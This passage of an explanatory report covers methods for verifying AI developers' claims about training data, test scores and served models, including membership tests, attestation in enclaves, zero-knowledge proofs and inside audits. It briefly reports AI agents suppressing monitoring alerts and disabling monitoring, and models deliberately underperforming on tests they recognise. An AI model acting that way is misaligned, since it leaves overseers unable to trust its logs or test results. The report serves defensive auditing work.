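Maini and colleagues propose testing a whole collection, such as all the chapters an author has published. A score that is only slightly better than a coin toss is almost useless for one text, but the small advantage adds up over a thousand texts. The test has four steps:

1. The owner supplies two sets of texts from the same source. The suspect set contains texts that the developer may have used, such as published chapters. The unseen set contains texts that it can't have used, such as unpublished drafts.
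2. A tester with grey-box access runs both sets through the model and calculates 52 scores for each text from the word probabilities. Some scores measure how well the model predicts the text, while others measure how much worse it does after small changes, such as typing errors or synonyms.
3. The tester splits each set in half. Using the first halves, a linear regression learns how much weight to give each score in order to tell suspect texts from unseen ones.
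4. The tester applies these weights to the second halves, which gives one number per text, and uses a t-test to check whether the two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

The weights are necessary because no single score works on every kind of text. The score based on replacing words with synonyms worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than chance on medical abstracts. With 52 scores to combine, the regression will always find some way to separate the first halves. The second halves provide a check, because a pattern that arose by chance shouldn't appear again in new texts.

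Suppose the averages for the suspect texts and the unseen texts differ by 0.02, and the standard deviation in each set is 0.2. With n texts in each set, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 × √(2 ÷ n), and the t statistic is the difference divided by this standard error. The last column shows the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the suspected direction.

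| Texts on each side | Standard error | t | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.7 | 24% |
| 500 | 0.013 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 2.2 | 1.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.004 | 5.0 | Less than one in a million |

If the numbers are normally distributed, a tester using this difference would correctly pick the suspect text from a random pair only about 53% of the time. With 1,000 texts on each side, the difference is still comfortably significant at the usual 5% level.

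In the experiments on the largest Pythia model, the method detected the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile. The p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance, was below 0.1 for every part and often below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. The method worked better on larger models, which memorise more.

Maini and colleagues also compared pairs of unseen sets and found no false positives, but they used only 500 texts on each side, which makes a small spurious difference harder to detect. The threshold of 0.1 is stricter than it looks, though, because they ran each test with ten random splits and combined the p-values with a formula that turns ten results of 0.05 into 0.40, and ten results of 0.01 into just under 0.1.

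### Tests that need only the model's answers

Maini and colleagues assume that a court or another neutral party can obtain the model's word probabilities. Many commercial models return only text, so other researchers have looked for tests that need only text.

*Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses fine-tuning services, which let customers train a developer's model on their own texts. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect collection, then asks the original and fine-tuned versions to complete other texts from the same collection. The tester repeats this with a collection the model has not seen and compares how much the completions changed in each case. The change tends to be larger for a collection the model was originally trained on, perhaps because fine-tuning revives what it had learned.

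On a small Pythia model, this method had an AUC of 0.979 across 22 parts of the Pile, compared with 0.789 for the method of Maini and colleagues. With a fixed threshold, it detected 15 of the 22 parts and raised no false alarms. On OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the p-value was 0.00006 for books thought to be in the training data and 0.71 for books thought not to be. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which books it used, so the GPT-3.5 result is weaker evidence than the Pythia results. A test on GPT-3.5 cost about $156 per collection, but the method works only if the developer allows fine-tuning.

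Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, look for answers that a model would be unlikely to give without having seen the dataset. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a public set of questions and answers, it explained verbs with an example about a dog joining a human on a bike ride, as the dataset does. But almost any model would give the same answer to some questions, such as one that names two of the three daughters of Alice's parents and asks for the third. In four categories of questions, 620 answers closely matched the dataset even before fine-tuning, compared with 1,490 afterwards.

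Zhou and colleagues therefore use as references five open models that never trained on the dataset. They fine-tune a copy of each on it, then check whether the suspect model's answers are closer to those of the originals or the copies. They tested this on four datasets, with 40 suspect models for each. The method made no mistakes when the suspect models that hadn't trained on the dataset had trained on unrelated data. In a harder test, those models had trained on the other half of the same dataset, and the method wrongly flagged 2 of 20 for one dataset and 3 of 20 for another.

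The reference models have 7 to 9 billion parameters each, so a university laboratory could probably run the test. However, the experiments covered only data used for fine-tuning, which is a small part of what a large model learns from. A developer could also weaken any of these tests by changing what its model outputs.

### The problem of a fair comparison

In dataset inference, a small difference becomes more convincing as the number of texts grows, whatever caused it. If editing makes published chapters slightly easier to predict than their drafts, a model trained on neither could show a 0.02 difference between them. With 5,000 texts, the test would wrongly make it look almost certain that the model had been trained on the published chapters.

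Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such tests cannot serve as proof because testers cannot reliably establish the false-positive rate. To do so, a tester would have to know how the same model would behave if it had not trained on the suspect texts. That would mean retraining it without them, which is very expensive even for the developer and impossible for an outsider. Testers instead estimate the rate using other texts, but Zhang and colleagues find problems with all the usual choices.

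| Comparison | Problem |
|---|---|
| Older suspect texts with texts from after the model's data ends | The newer texts cover different events and may differ in style |
| Texts from just before and just after the data ends | This works only for texts from around that date, and the developer may have collected that source much earlier |
| Published texts with unpublished drafts | The drafts are less polished, and other people quote and discuss the published version |

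They illustrate the last problem with *Harry Potter*. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Suppose also that a developer removes every passage of the books from its training data. The real text will still be more predictable to its model than a version about Leo Osborne, because the model was trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

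Maini and colleagues require that the two sets come from the same distribution and that the unseen one stay private. Their results on the Pile suggest that false positives are rare when these conditions hold. Zhang and colleagues object that results from a model with known data don't reveal the error rate for a commercial model. The Pile was also an unusually favorable test because its creators chose the unseen texts at random, while authors rarely choose at random which draft to publish.

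An author could partly check for bias by running the same test on a model released before the book. If the older model also predicts the published chapters better than the drafts, editing probably explains some of the difference. This wouldn't solve the *Harry Potter* problem, because the older model also predates the reviews and fan sites. Without a random choice like the Pile's, a positive result is a good reason to question the developer, but not proof.

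### Planted markers

Owners can avoid the problem by making a random choice before they publish. For example, a newspaper could pick a nine-digit number at random and hide it in the code of a web page, where a crawler will collect it but readers won't see it. A tester can later compare how well a model predicts this number with how well it predicts other numbers the newspaper could have picked.

If the model has never seen the page, the real number is no more likely to rank first than any other candidate. The chance that it ranks among the top k of N candidates is therefore at most k ÷ N. For example, the chance that it ranks in the top three of 1,000 by coincidence is at most 0.3%. The test doesn't require retraining the model or finding comparable texts.

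The marker must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. The newspaper would also need to prove that it picked the number beforehand, perhaps by depositing a hash of it with a third party. Otherwise the developer could reply that the newspaper chose a number to which the model already assigned a high probability. Markers don't help with texts that developers have already collected, and the ranking requires the model's word probabilities.

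A watermark hides the random choice in the wording. Software that generates text divides the vocabulary into green and red words according to a secret key, and slightly favours the green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text will also favour them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green words when about nine would be expected. The probability of this happening by chance is about seven in 100 trillion. A test can detect a watermark even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked, but few publishers supply close to 5% of a large model's data.

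Zhang and colleagues also accept long copied passages as evidence. If a short prompt leads a model to produce several distinctive sentences word for word, coincidence is practically impossible. But the model may have learned the passage from someone else's copy, so the developer could still truthfully deny collecting the owner's website.

### Leaked benchmark questions

Similar tests can show whether benchmark questions leaked into the training data. Benchmark creators can prepare for leaks better than most authors can. If they have 2,000 questions, they can publish a random 1,000 and keep the rest private as the comparable unseen set that dataset inference needs.

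They may not need word probabilities, because a model that has memorised the public answers should score higher on the public half. With scores near 60%, the standard error of the difference between the halves is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. A two-point gap could easily be chance, but a ten-point gap almost certainly isn't.

Another test uses the order of the questions in the published file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not predict it better than a shuffled version, except by chance. The probability that such a model would predict the published order better than all of 999 random shuffles is one in 1,000.

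The *Harry Potter* problem matters less for benchmarks, because a model's score is inflated whether it learned the answers from the benchmark file or from a blog post that discussed them.

### Why tests can't confirm a complete list

If a developer lists ten datasets in its EU summary, a reliable positive test for an eleventh would show that the list is incomplete. It would also refute a statement such as "we did not use X". A negative test doesn't show that the developer left X out. The tester may have had too few texts, or the model may have retained too little of X to detect. For example, the method of Xiong and colleagues missed seven of the 22 parts of the Pile, all of which were in Pythia's training data.

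Testing more collections has limited value. Outsiders can test only the collections they think of, and they need suitable comparison texts for each. More tests also produce more false positives. If someone tested 1,000 collections that the developer had never used, a 5% significance threshold would falsely flag about 50 of them.

Even a reliable positive result may not contradict a vague summary. If a developer reports only that it used "publicly available websites", evidence that it used a particular newspaper's site is consistent with this. A list of the websites crawled would be far more useful, because the owner of a site missing from the list could use a marker to show that the list was incomplete.

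### Proofs of training

To show that a list of training data is complete, the developer has to account for the whole training run. An auditor could repeat the run and compare the results, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this would need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined. Small hardware variations would also keep even an honest repeat from producing exactly the same weights. There are two main ways to avoid repeating the whole run.

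| Method | What the developer hands over | What the auditor does | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repeat | Data, code and settings | Trains the model again | About 100% of the original training |
| Proof-of-training-data | Data, code, settings and copies of the model saved during training | Tests each stage on a sample of the data and retrains a few stages | About 1.3%, plus the retraining |
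| Zero-knowledge proof | Hashes of the data and model, and a cryptographic proof | Checks the proof | Low for the auditor, but many times the original training for the developer |

In proof-of-training-data, the developer first hashes the training data and uses the hashes to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the training texts. Changing even one character of the data would produce a completely different order, so it is very hard for a developer to finish a model and then invent a more respectable dataset that would have led to the same weights.

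During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Choi and colleagues found that a model predicts texts especially well just after training on them, and that this advantage gradually fades. The auditor can therefore check whether each checkpoint does best on the texts that the developer says were used just before it was saved. Running this check on 1% of the data accounts for most of the 1.3% overhead.

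If something looks suspicious, the auditor starts from one checkpoint, retrains on the declared data and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code, equal to 5% of the segment's data, to one segment of training. The memory check didn't detect the code because the auditor can't test for texts they don't know about. But the weights had changed unusually much during that segment, and retraining on the declared data produced weights noticeably different from the next checkpoint's.

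The auditor can also choose segments at random. If 1% of the segments are false, the chance of finding at least one in 300 random checks is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.1% were false, the auditor would need about ten times as many checks for the same chance. These figures assume that retraining always exposes a false segment.

The compute and storage needed for verification depend on how finely the developer divides the training run. The GPT-2 experiment had 18 segments, so retraining one would take about 5.6% of the original training compute. With 10,000 segments, checking 300 would take 3%, but the developer would have to store 10,000 checkpoints. For a model with 405 billion parameters, like the largest Llama 3.1, the weights in those checkpoints alone would take up about 8 petabytes at two bytes per parameter.

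Choi and colleagues say the method misses small additions of data and so can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows that data in advance. This is a serious gap, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The developer also has to trust the auditor with its data, code and weights, although Choi and colleagues suggest keeping these on a secure system that both sides trust.

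A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would let the developer keep its dataset and model secret. The developer could publish hashes of both, then prove that training on that dataset produced that model. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that checking a proof of a computation typically takes much less work than repeating the computation. In principle, a publisher could also ask for proof that no file in the dataset has the same hash as any of its own files, but this would miss a copy with slightly different formatting.

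The obstacle is that producing the proof requires orders of magnitude more computation than training alone, according to Guo and colleagues. If the factor were 1,000, proving a one-month training run would take about 83 years on the same hardware. Guo and colleagues instead use attestation, in which the hardware signs a record of each step. This slowed training by less than 12% in their experiments.

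Even a perfect proof wouldn't show that the developer had described the data correctly. A developer could prove that it trained on a folder labelled "licensed news" when the folder actually contained pirated books, so someone would still have to inspect the data. The proof would also cover only one training run. SpeakLeash built Bielik on a model from Mistral, so a complete record of SpeakLeash's own training would include none of the data that Mistral used. If a developer trained on synthetic data, the auditor would see the generated texts but not the data used to train the model that generated them.

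## Claims about test results: repeating tests and attesting them

A test score is easier to check than a claim about training data because an outsider can often run the same test through the public interface and compare the results. The main difficulty is matching the developer's setup.

### Running the test again

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) contains much of what an outsider needs to repeat the tests. Google names the exact version of the model and says that it normally used the default sampling settings, a high level of thinking and one attempt per question. For smaller tests, it averaged several runs.

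Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) includes a result that would be harder to repeat. Google averaged five runs of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, but used an internal version of its harness, the software that gives the model its tools. An outsider with a different harness could get a different score even if both reported their results honestly.

Outsiders also need to know how large a gap between two scores chance could produce. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model scored 58.9%, and they give Meta's own figure as 66.7%. The standard error of their score is √(0.589 × 0.411 ÷ 500), or 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors in each direction, is 54.6% to 63.2%. Meta's figure is well outside that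 range, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to prompting, because Meta showed the model five worked examples and they showed it none. That is plausible, but they may also have compared two versions of the model. They ran the version trained to follow instructions, which Meta's model card lists at 69.4%, while the base model is listed at 66.7%.

They also ran a compressed copy of the model on three computer setups and got 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. They attribute the differences to randomness in how the model chooses words. In the 51.4% run, the software couldn't interpret some of the answers. Leaving those out, a scoring choice that a developer might not think to mention, would raise the score to 57.4%.

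The table shows the margins for scores near 60%. The last column assumes that the developer and the outsider each used a separate random set of questions.

| Questions in each run | 95% margin for one score | Gap needed between two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 13.6 points |
| 500 | ±4.3 points | 6.1 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | 1.4 points |

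Asking the same questions several times narrows the margin of error less than asking new ones. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) tested Gemini models on 3,200 medical scenarios, five times each. For a model that followed the recommendations 71.6% of the time, the margin was about ±1.3 points. The formula above gives ±1.6 for a single run and ±0.7 for 16,000 different scenarios.

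If the developer publishes its mark for every question, an outsider can detect much smaller gaps. Suppose the developer's run got 300 of 500 questions right and the outsider's run got 280 of the same 500. According to the table, that four-point gap could easily be chance. But if the two runs disagree on only 40 questions, and the developer's run was right on 30 of those, chance is a much less likely explanation. If neither run had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time.

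A claimed score can be true even if it differs from another score by more than chance can explain. The two very different virology scores for OpenAI's o3, for example, were both genuine.

### Is it the same model?

Two scores sometimes differ because they come from different models. Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena was a customised Llama 4, and safeguards routed many requests for Claude Fable 5.1 to an older model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that a user can't check whether a routing service has secretly substituted another model to save money.

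Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a statistical check called model equality testing. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how closely pairs of answers match. If the models are the same, the provider's answers should resemble the trusted copy's answers about as much as the trusted copy's answers resemble one another. The tester can repeatedly shuffle the labels marking each answer's source to see how large a difference chance would produce.

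*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a related method. The tester scores each answer from the provider and ranks it among, say, 100 answers from the trusted copy. An honest provider's answers should spread evenly across the ranks, so a cluster at one end suggests a different model.

Both methods work poorly when a provider sends only some requests to a substitute model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites evidence that model equality testing fails when the substitute receives 20% of requests or fewer. Detection is harder still because honest providers choose their own temperature, hidden instructions and repetition penalties, all of which change the text. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) adapted both tests to allow for this variation, but with 200 requests, neither detected a 10% substitution.

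TokenRhythm's own test uses the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer is. It then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. The tester raises an alarm if there are more of these than the claimed model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. A test of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

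The table shows how often the test detected substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B when it used 200 requests and each provider's default settings. TokenRhythm simulated the cheating by mixing real answers from the substitute with answers from its own copy of the claimed model.

| Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
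| Qwen3.6-27B from an independent provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same older model on different platforms. Doubling the requests to 400 raised the detection rate for a 10% substitution from 69% to 93% for the independent provider's copy, but the rate stayed at zero for the developer's. A test that detects no substitution is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

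Across 26 apparently honest services, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. That could still be too high for screening a large market. If 10 of 1,000 providers cheated and the test caught them all, a 6.9% rate would also flag about 68 of the 990 honest ones. Repeating the test might not clear them, since an unusual setting that caused the first alarm would probably cause another.

The test also needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) avoids the need for weights when checking companies that resell access, by collecting reference answers from a trusted service. No such service exists if the developer itself is under suspicion. An evaluator with access before release could save the model's answers and compare them with the public model's later, but would still have to trust that the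 developer had supplied the right model.

### Running the test inside an enclave

An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read. Its chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code and files it ran. Schnabl and colleagues use both to link a score to a particular model and test:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test's questions and code.
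2. A computer starts an enclave with publicly known software. The chip signs a hash of that software with a secret key that nobody can extract.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature and confirm that the hash is the one they expect. Each then encrypts its files so that only this enclave can open them, and uploads them.
4. The enclave hashes the model and the test, runs the test and calculates one overall score.
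5. The chip signs a statement linking these hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. When people later use the model through another enclave, its software checks the model's hash against the log and attaches a signed statement to each answer.

An outsider can check the signature without seeing the weights or the questions. A developer couldn't claim a higher score without forging the signature.

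The 2025 prototype ran in Amazon's enclaves, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to four bits per weight. It ran 500 prompts for each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarisation and toxic responses. The enclaves couldn't use GPUs, so the prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU.

The paper reports prices per 100,000 tokens of $5.80 for the enclave, $2.61 for an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 for a GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 2.2 times as much as the processor and 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's.

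Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. Song reports that an enclave on NVIDIA's H100 reduces speed by 2.9% when the chip handles 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handles one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after tuning, a later generation of chips performed almost as well with an enclave as without one.

If the full model is too large, an enclave can compress it and attest that the smaller copy came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then test the copy and deploy the original. But the copy may behave differently. In their tests, the compressed model scored 51.4% on general knowledge and the original scored 58.9%, though the two models had similar rates of toxic responses, at 2.4% and 2.6%.

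### The double-blind pilot

In ordinary outside testing, either the evaluator sends questions through the developer's interface, revealing them to a company that could train on them, or the developer hands over its weights and could lose control of them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 27, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind and its partners had tried to avoid both risks with an enclave.

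AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MLCommons supplied prompts for AVERI's test. The parties used PySyft, software supplied by the nonprofit OpenMined, to submit files and approve code.

| Party | What it brought | What it could see | What the enclave hid from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The weights and the code that runs the model | Its own model | The prompts and the model's answers |
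| AVERI | Unused prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate test | The prompts and answers, which its staff graded | The weights |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Its own private prompts | Its prompts and the answers | The weights |

AVERI's prompts were meant to make the model produce harmful content on subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's prompts focused on content that would be harmful in the local context. No model had processed the MLCommons prompts before, so none could have learned the answers from them.

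Both sides may also have code they want to keep secret, and secret code inside an enclave could copy the other side's files out. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the pilot's technical report, proposes letting each side hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Each side reads the rest, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve.

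The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Rebuilding Gemini's software from publicly available parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to go ahead even though nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code. Hidden code could in principle make a model behave differently during a test. There is no sign that this happened, but AVERI could not rule it out.

The pilot also relied heavily on Google. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the company under test, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from source and get the same hash, because each build includes a private signing key. Repeating the pilot on another company's cloud would be more convincing.

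The technical report gives no scores, so outsiders learned that the procedure can work but not how the model performed. It also mentions version 1.0 of AILuminate in one place and version 1.4 in another. Publishing a hash of the test would remove this ambiguity.

The 2026 pilot was still a clear advance on an earlier trial. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute tried PySyft in 2024 with GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset, both already public. Trask and colleagues say the test used five rows of that dataset. They think the main obstacle now is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. But the pilot ran a small model on one GPU, and they have yet to extend the method to the large groups of chips that the biggest models need.

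### Tang's proposal for a lasting record

The pilot kept its evidence private. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, wants developers to create a record that the public can eventually check. Tang's *Safety cases we can check together* (2026) compares AI models with operating systems. Users can often confirm that they have the same operating system software as everyone else, but they can't confirm this for an AI model from its name, because the developer can change the model and keep the name.

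Tang proposes three steps:

1. The developer includes a hash in the name of every version it deploys.
2. It runs the tests for its system card in an enclave, which permanently records the complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. It places an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance. The condition might be that public models have already overtaken it on every risk that the developer tracks.

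After the release, anyone could compare the model's hash with the one in the record and run the tests again, so a developer that had lied about a score would have to expect to be caught. For a model that people can already download, the hash would help immediately. For example, a hash would have let readers see that Meta's Arena entry was not the Llama 4 they could download.

Users can't compute the hash of a closed model, so at first they have to take the developer's word for it. Unless the developer also attested its public service, it could publish the hash of one model and serve another until the release date. The release condition could also be disputed, because someone has to decide when public models have overtaken the old one. A developer could delay that decision for years, and by then few people may care about the score.

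Repeating the transcripts exactly would also require a record of the software used and the number of requests processed together, in addition to the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that a model's calculations vary slightly with these settings. One changed word can alter everything that follows.

### Proving each answer

Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs before the release to show that the hidden model produced particular answers. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them much as a hash does. It then produces a proof for each answer, showing that the committed model generated that answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or trusting a chip maker.

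These proofs used to be impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic and academic researchers | MoonMath.ai |
| Model in the main experiment | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
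| Speed | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
| Time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead, and *Sable* (Solberg) gives the other figures for both systems. The overheads aren't directly comparable because each uses a different baseline. FlashProve also checks only one token by default, whereas Sable checks the whole reply.

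At these speeds, proving every answer to every customer would be far too expensive, but proving a test is affordable. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so a test of 500 questions at that length would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU. This estimate may not hold for long tests, because Solberg measured Sable on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a budget of one million for a single design task.

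Sable is also currently unsuitable for closed models because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely.

Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model slightly. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On two larger tests of other models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals. If the developer serves customers the original, the proof applies to a similar but not identical model.

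Song's FlashProve-Next, a separate project from Anthropic's despite the name, leaves the customer's model unchanged and proves a random sample of its calculations. But with the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass. Proving a full reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 103 times as long as generating it.

### Genuine scores that mislead

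An attestation or proof shows that a certain file produced a certain score, but the test may still be a poor one, or the model may have recognised it and performed badly on purpose. A valid signature would not have made OpenAI's virology score for o3 any less misleading.

The developer may also have run other tests and attested only the best result. Outsiders could see this in the public log only if the log had to include every run.

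The public may also be using a different model file from the one that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues' last step would solve this, but only if the developer also serves its customers from enclaves. Even then, the hash has to cover the safeguards and instructions as well as the weights.

Finally, an attestation is only as reliable as the enclave that produces it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes the security firm's audit of Meta's system for processing private messages with AI. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them serious. In one case, the system loaded some settings after the chip had computed the hash, so an insider could have changed the software's behavior without invalidating the attestation. In another, someone who broke into an enclave once could have reused its attestation indefinitely.

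Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits regards the issues as mistakes in this system rather than flaws in the idea of enclaves, but expects similar mistakes in other systems. Such a mistake in an attested test could let a developer alter the score without invalidating the signature.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This would make a score harder to fake, but it would put the weights and the test questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

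## Access inside the company and penalties for false statements

An attestation covers one test on one computer. It can't show whether a safeguard ran on every request for the past year, whether anyone warned a manager that it had failed, or which results staff set aside before writing the system card. The evidence on these questions is in the company's logs, its records and its employees' memories. Outsiders therefore need either access inside the company or a law that penalizes false statements.

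### How an inside audit works

Suppose a developer named Birch states that a filter against biological misuse checked every request to its model during 2026. The auditor and Birch first agree on which services and dates the audit covers and what counts as a check. If the audit covers only the public product, it will miss employees' use of the model. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including models that only its staff can use.

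The auditor then asks for evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest access to the inner workings of models, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff. At Birch, the auditor might use them like this:

| Question | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Did the filter run? | Logs from the model and from the filter | Every request in the model's log also appears in the filter's log |
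| Who knew about a failure? | Alerts, messages, minutes and interviews | The dates and accounts agree |
| Which results did staff set aside? | Records of computing jobs | Every test run has a result on file |

The last check could reveal a test that the developer never mentioned, because running a test uses computing time, which leaves a record even if nobody writes up the result.

Software can compare the two logs for the whole year, but people have to read the messages and minutes, usually from a sample of dates. If the filter failed for three days and the auditor reads messages from 30 random days, the chance of missing all three is about 77%. With 120 days, it is still about 30%. An eleven-month gap, like the one in Anthropic's classifiers, would be hard to miss.

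The auditor also has to check that the logs are reliable. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If Birch's models could do the same, a log showing no problems would be poor evidence that nothing went wrong. The auditor would need a second record that the models couldn't alter, such as one kept by a cloud provider.

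To find omissions, the auditor has to start from a source other than the company's own incident register. Checking a sample of entries in Birch's register can show that those entries are accurate, but it can't reveal an incident that nobody entered. The auditor might instead collect complaints from outsiders and internal messages about unexpected behaviour, then check whether each incident they describe is in the register.

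Comparing the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose the register has 40 incidents and the auditor's search finds 30, of which 20 are in the register. The register contains two-thirds of the incidents the search found. If it contains the same share of all incidents, there were about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents tend to end up on both lists and make the register look more complete than it is.

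Interviews are most useful when employees haven't seen the company's official answers, as in METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

Finally, the auditor gives an opinion. Financial auditors have four standard options: approve the accounts, approve them with stated exceptions, reject them, or decline to give an opinion because they lack evidence. The last option would be valuable in AI, where an evaluator with little access may otherwise write a mild report that sounds like approval. Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. They also want the conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For example, an opinion on Birch's filter might lapse when Birch replaces the model.

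### What each level of assurance could detect

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The table below uses their descriptions, and its last two columns apply them to Birch's claim.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss |
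|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | A filter that fails during the audit | A failure earlier in the year that Birch doesn't mention |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer company statements and a broader view of the company | Logs that contradict the published claim | Records that Birch withholds or alters consistently |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than AAL-2 | Contradictions between systems that AAL-2 takes on trust | A thorough, well-organised deception |
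| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out material deception | A coordinated attempt to deceive the auditor | Minor errors, and changes after the audit |

Until the top two levels become feasible, even a good audit of Birch would depend partly on Birch's honesty. AAL-2 would still be a considerable improvement, because an ordinary mistake usually leaves records that contradict each other, and few companies would falsify all of them to hide the mistake.

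### Audit cards

Readers of an audit need to know what the auditor saw and who paid for the work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors report this in a structured audit card with six features, either as a separate document or as part of a system card. Throughout the card, the auditor should also justify the methods and state the assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They gave each feature 2 points for a comprehensive account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none.

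| Feature | What the auditor should report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
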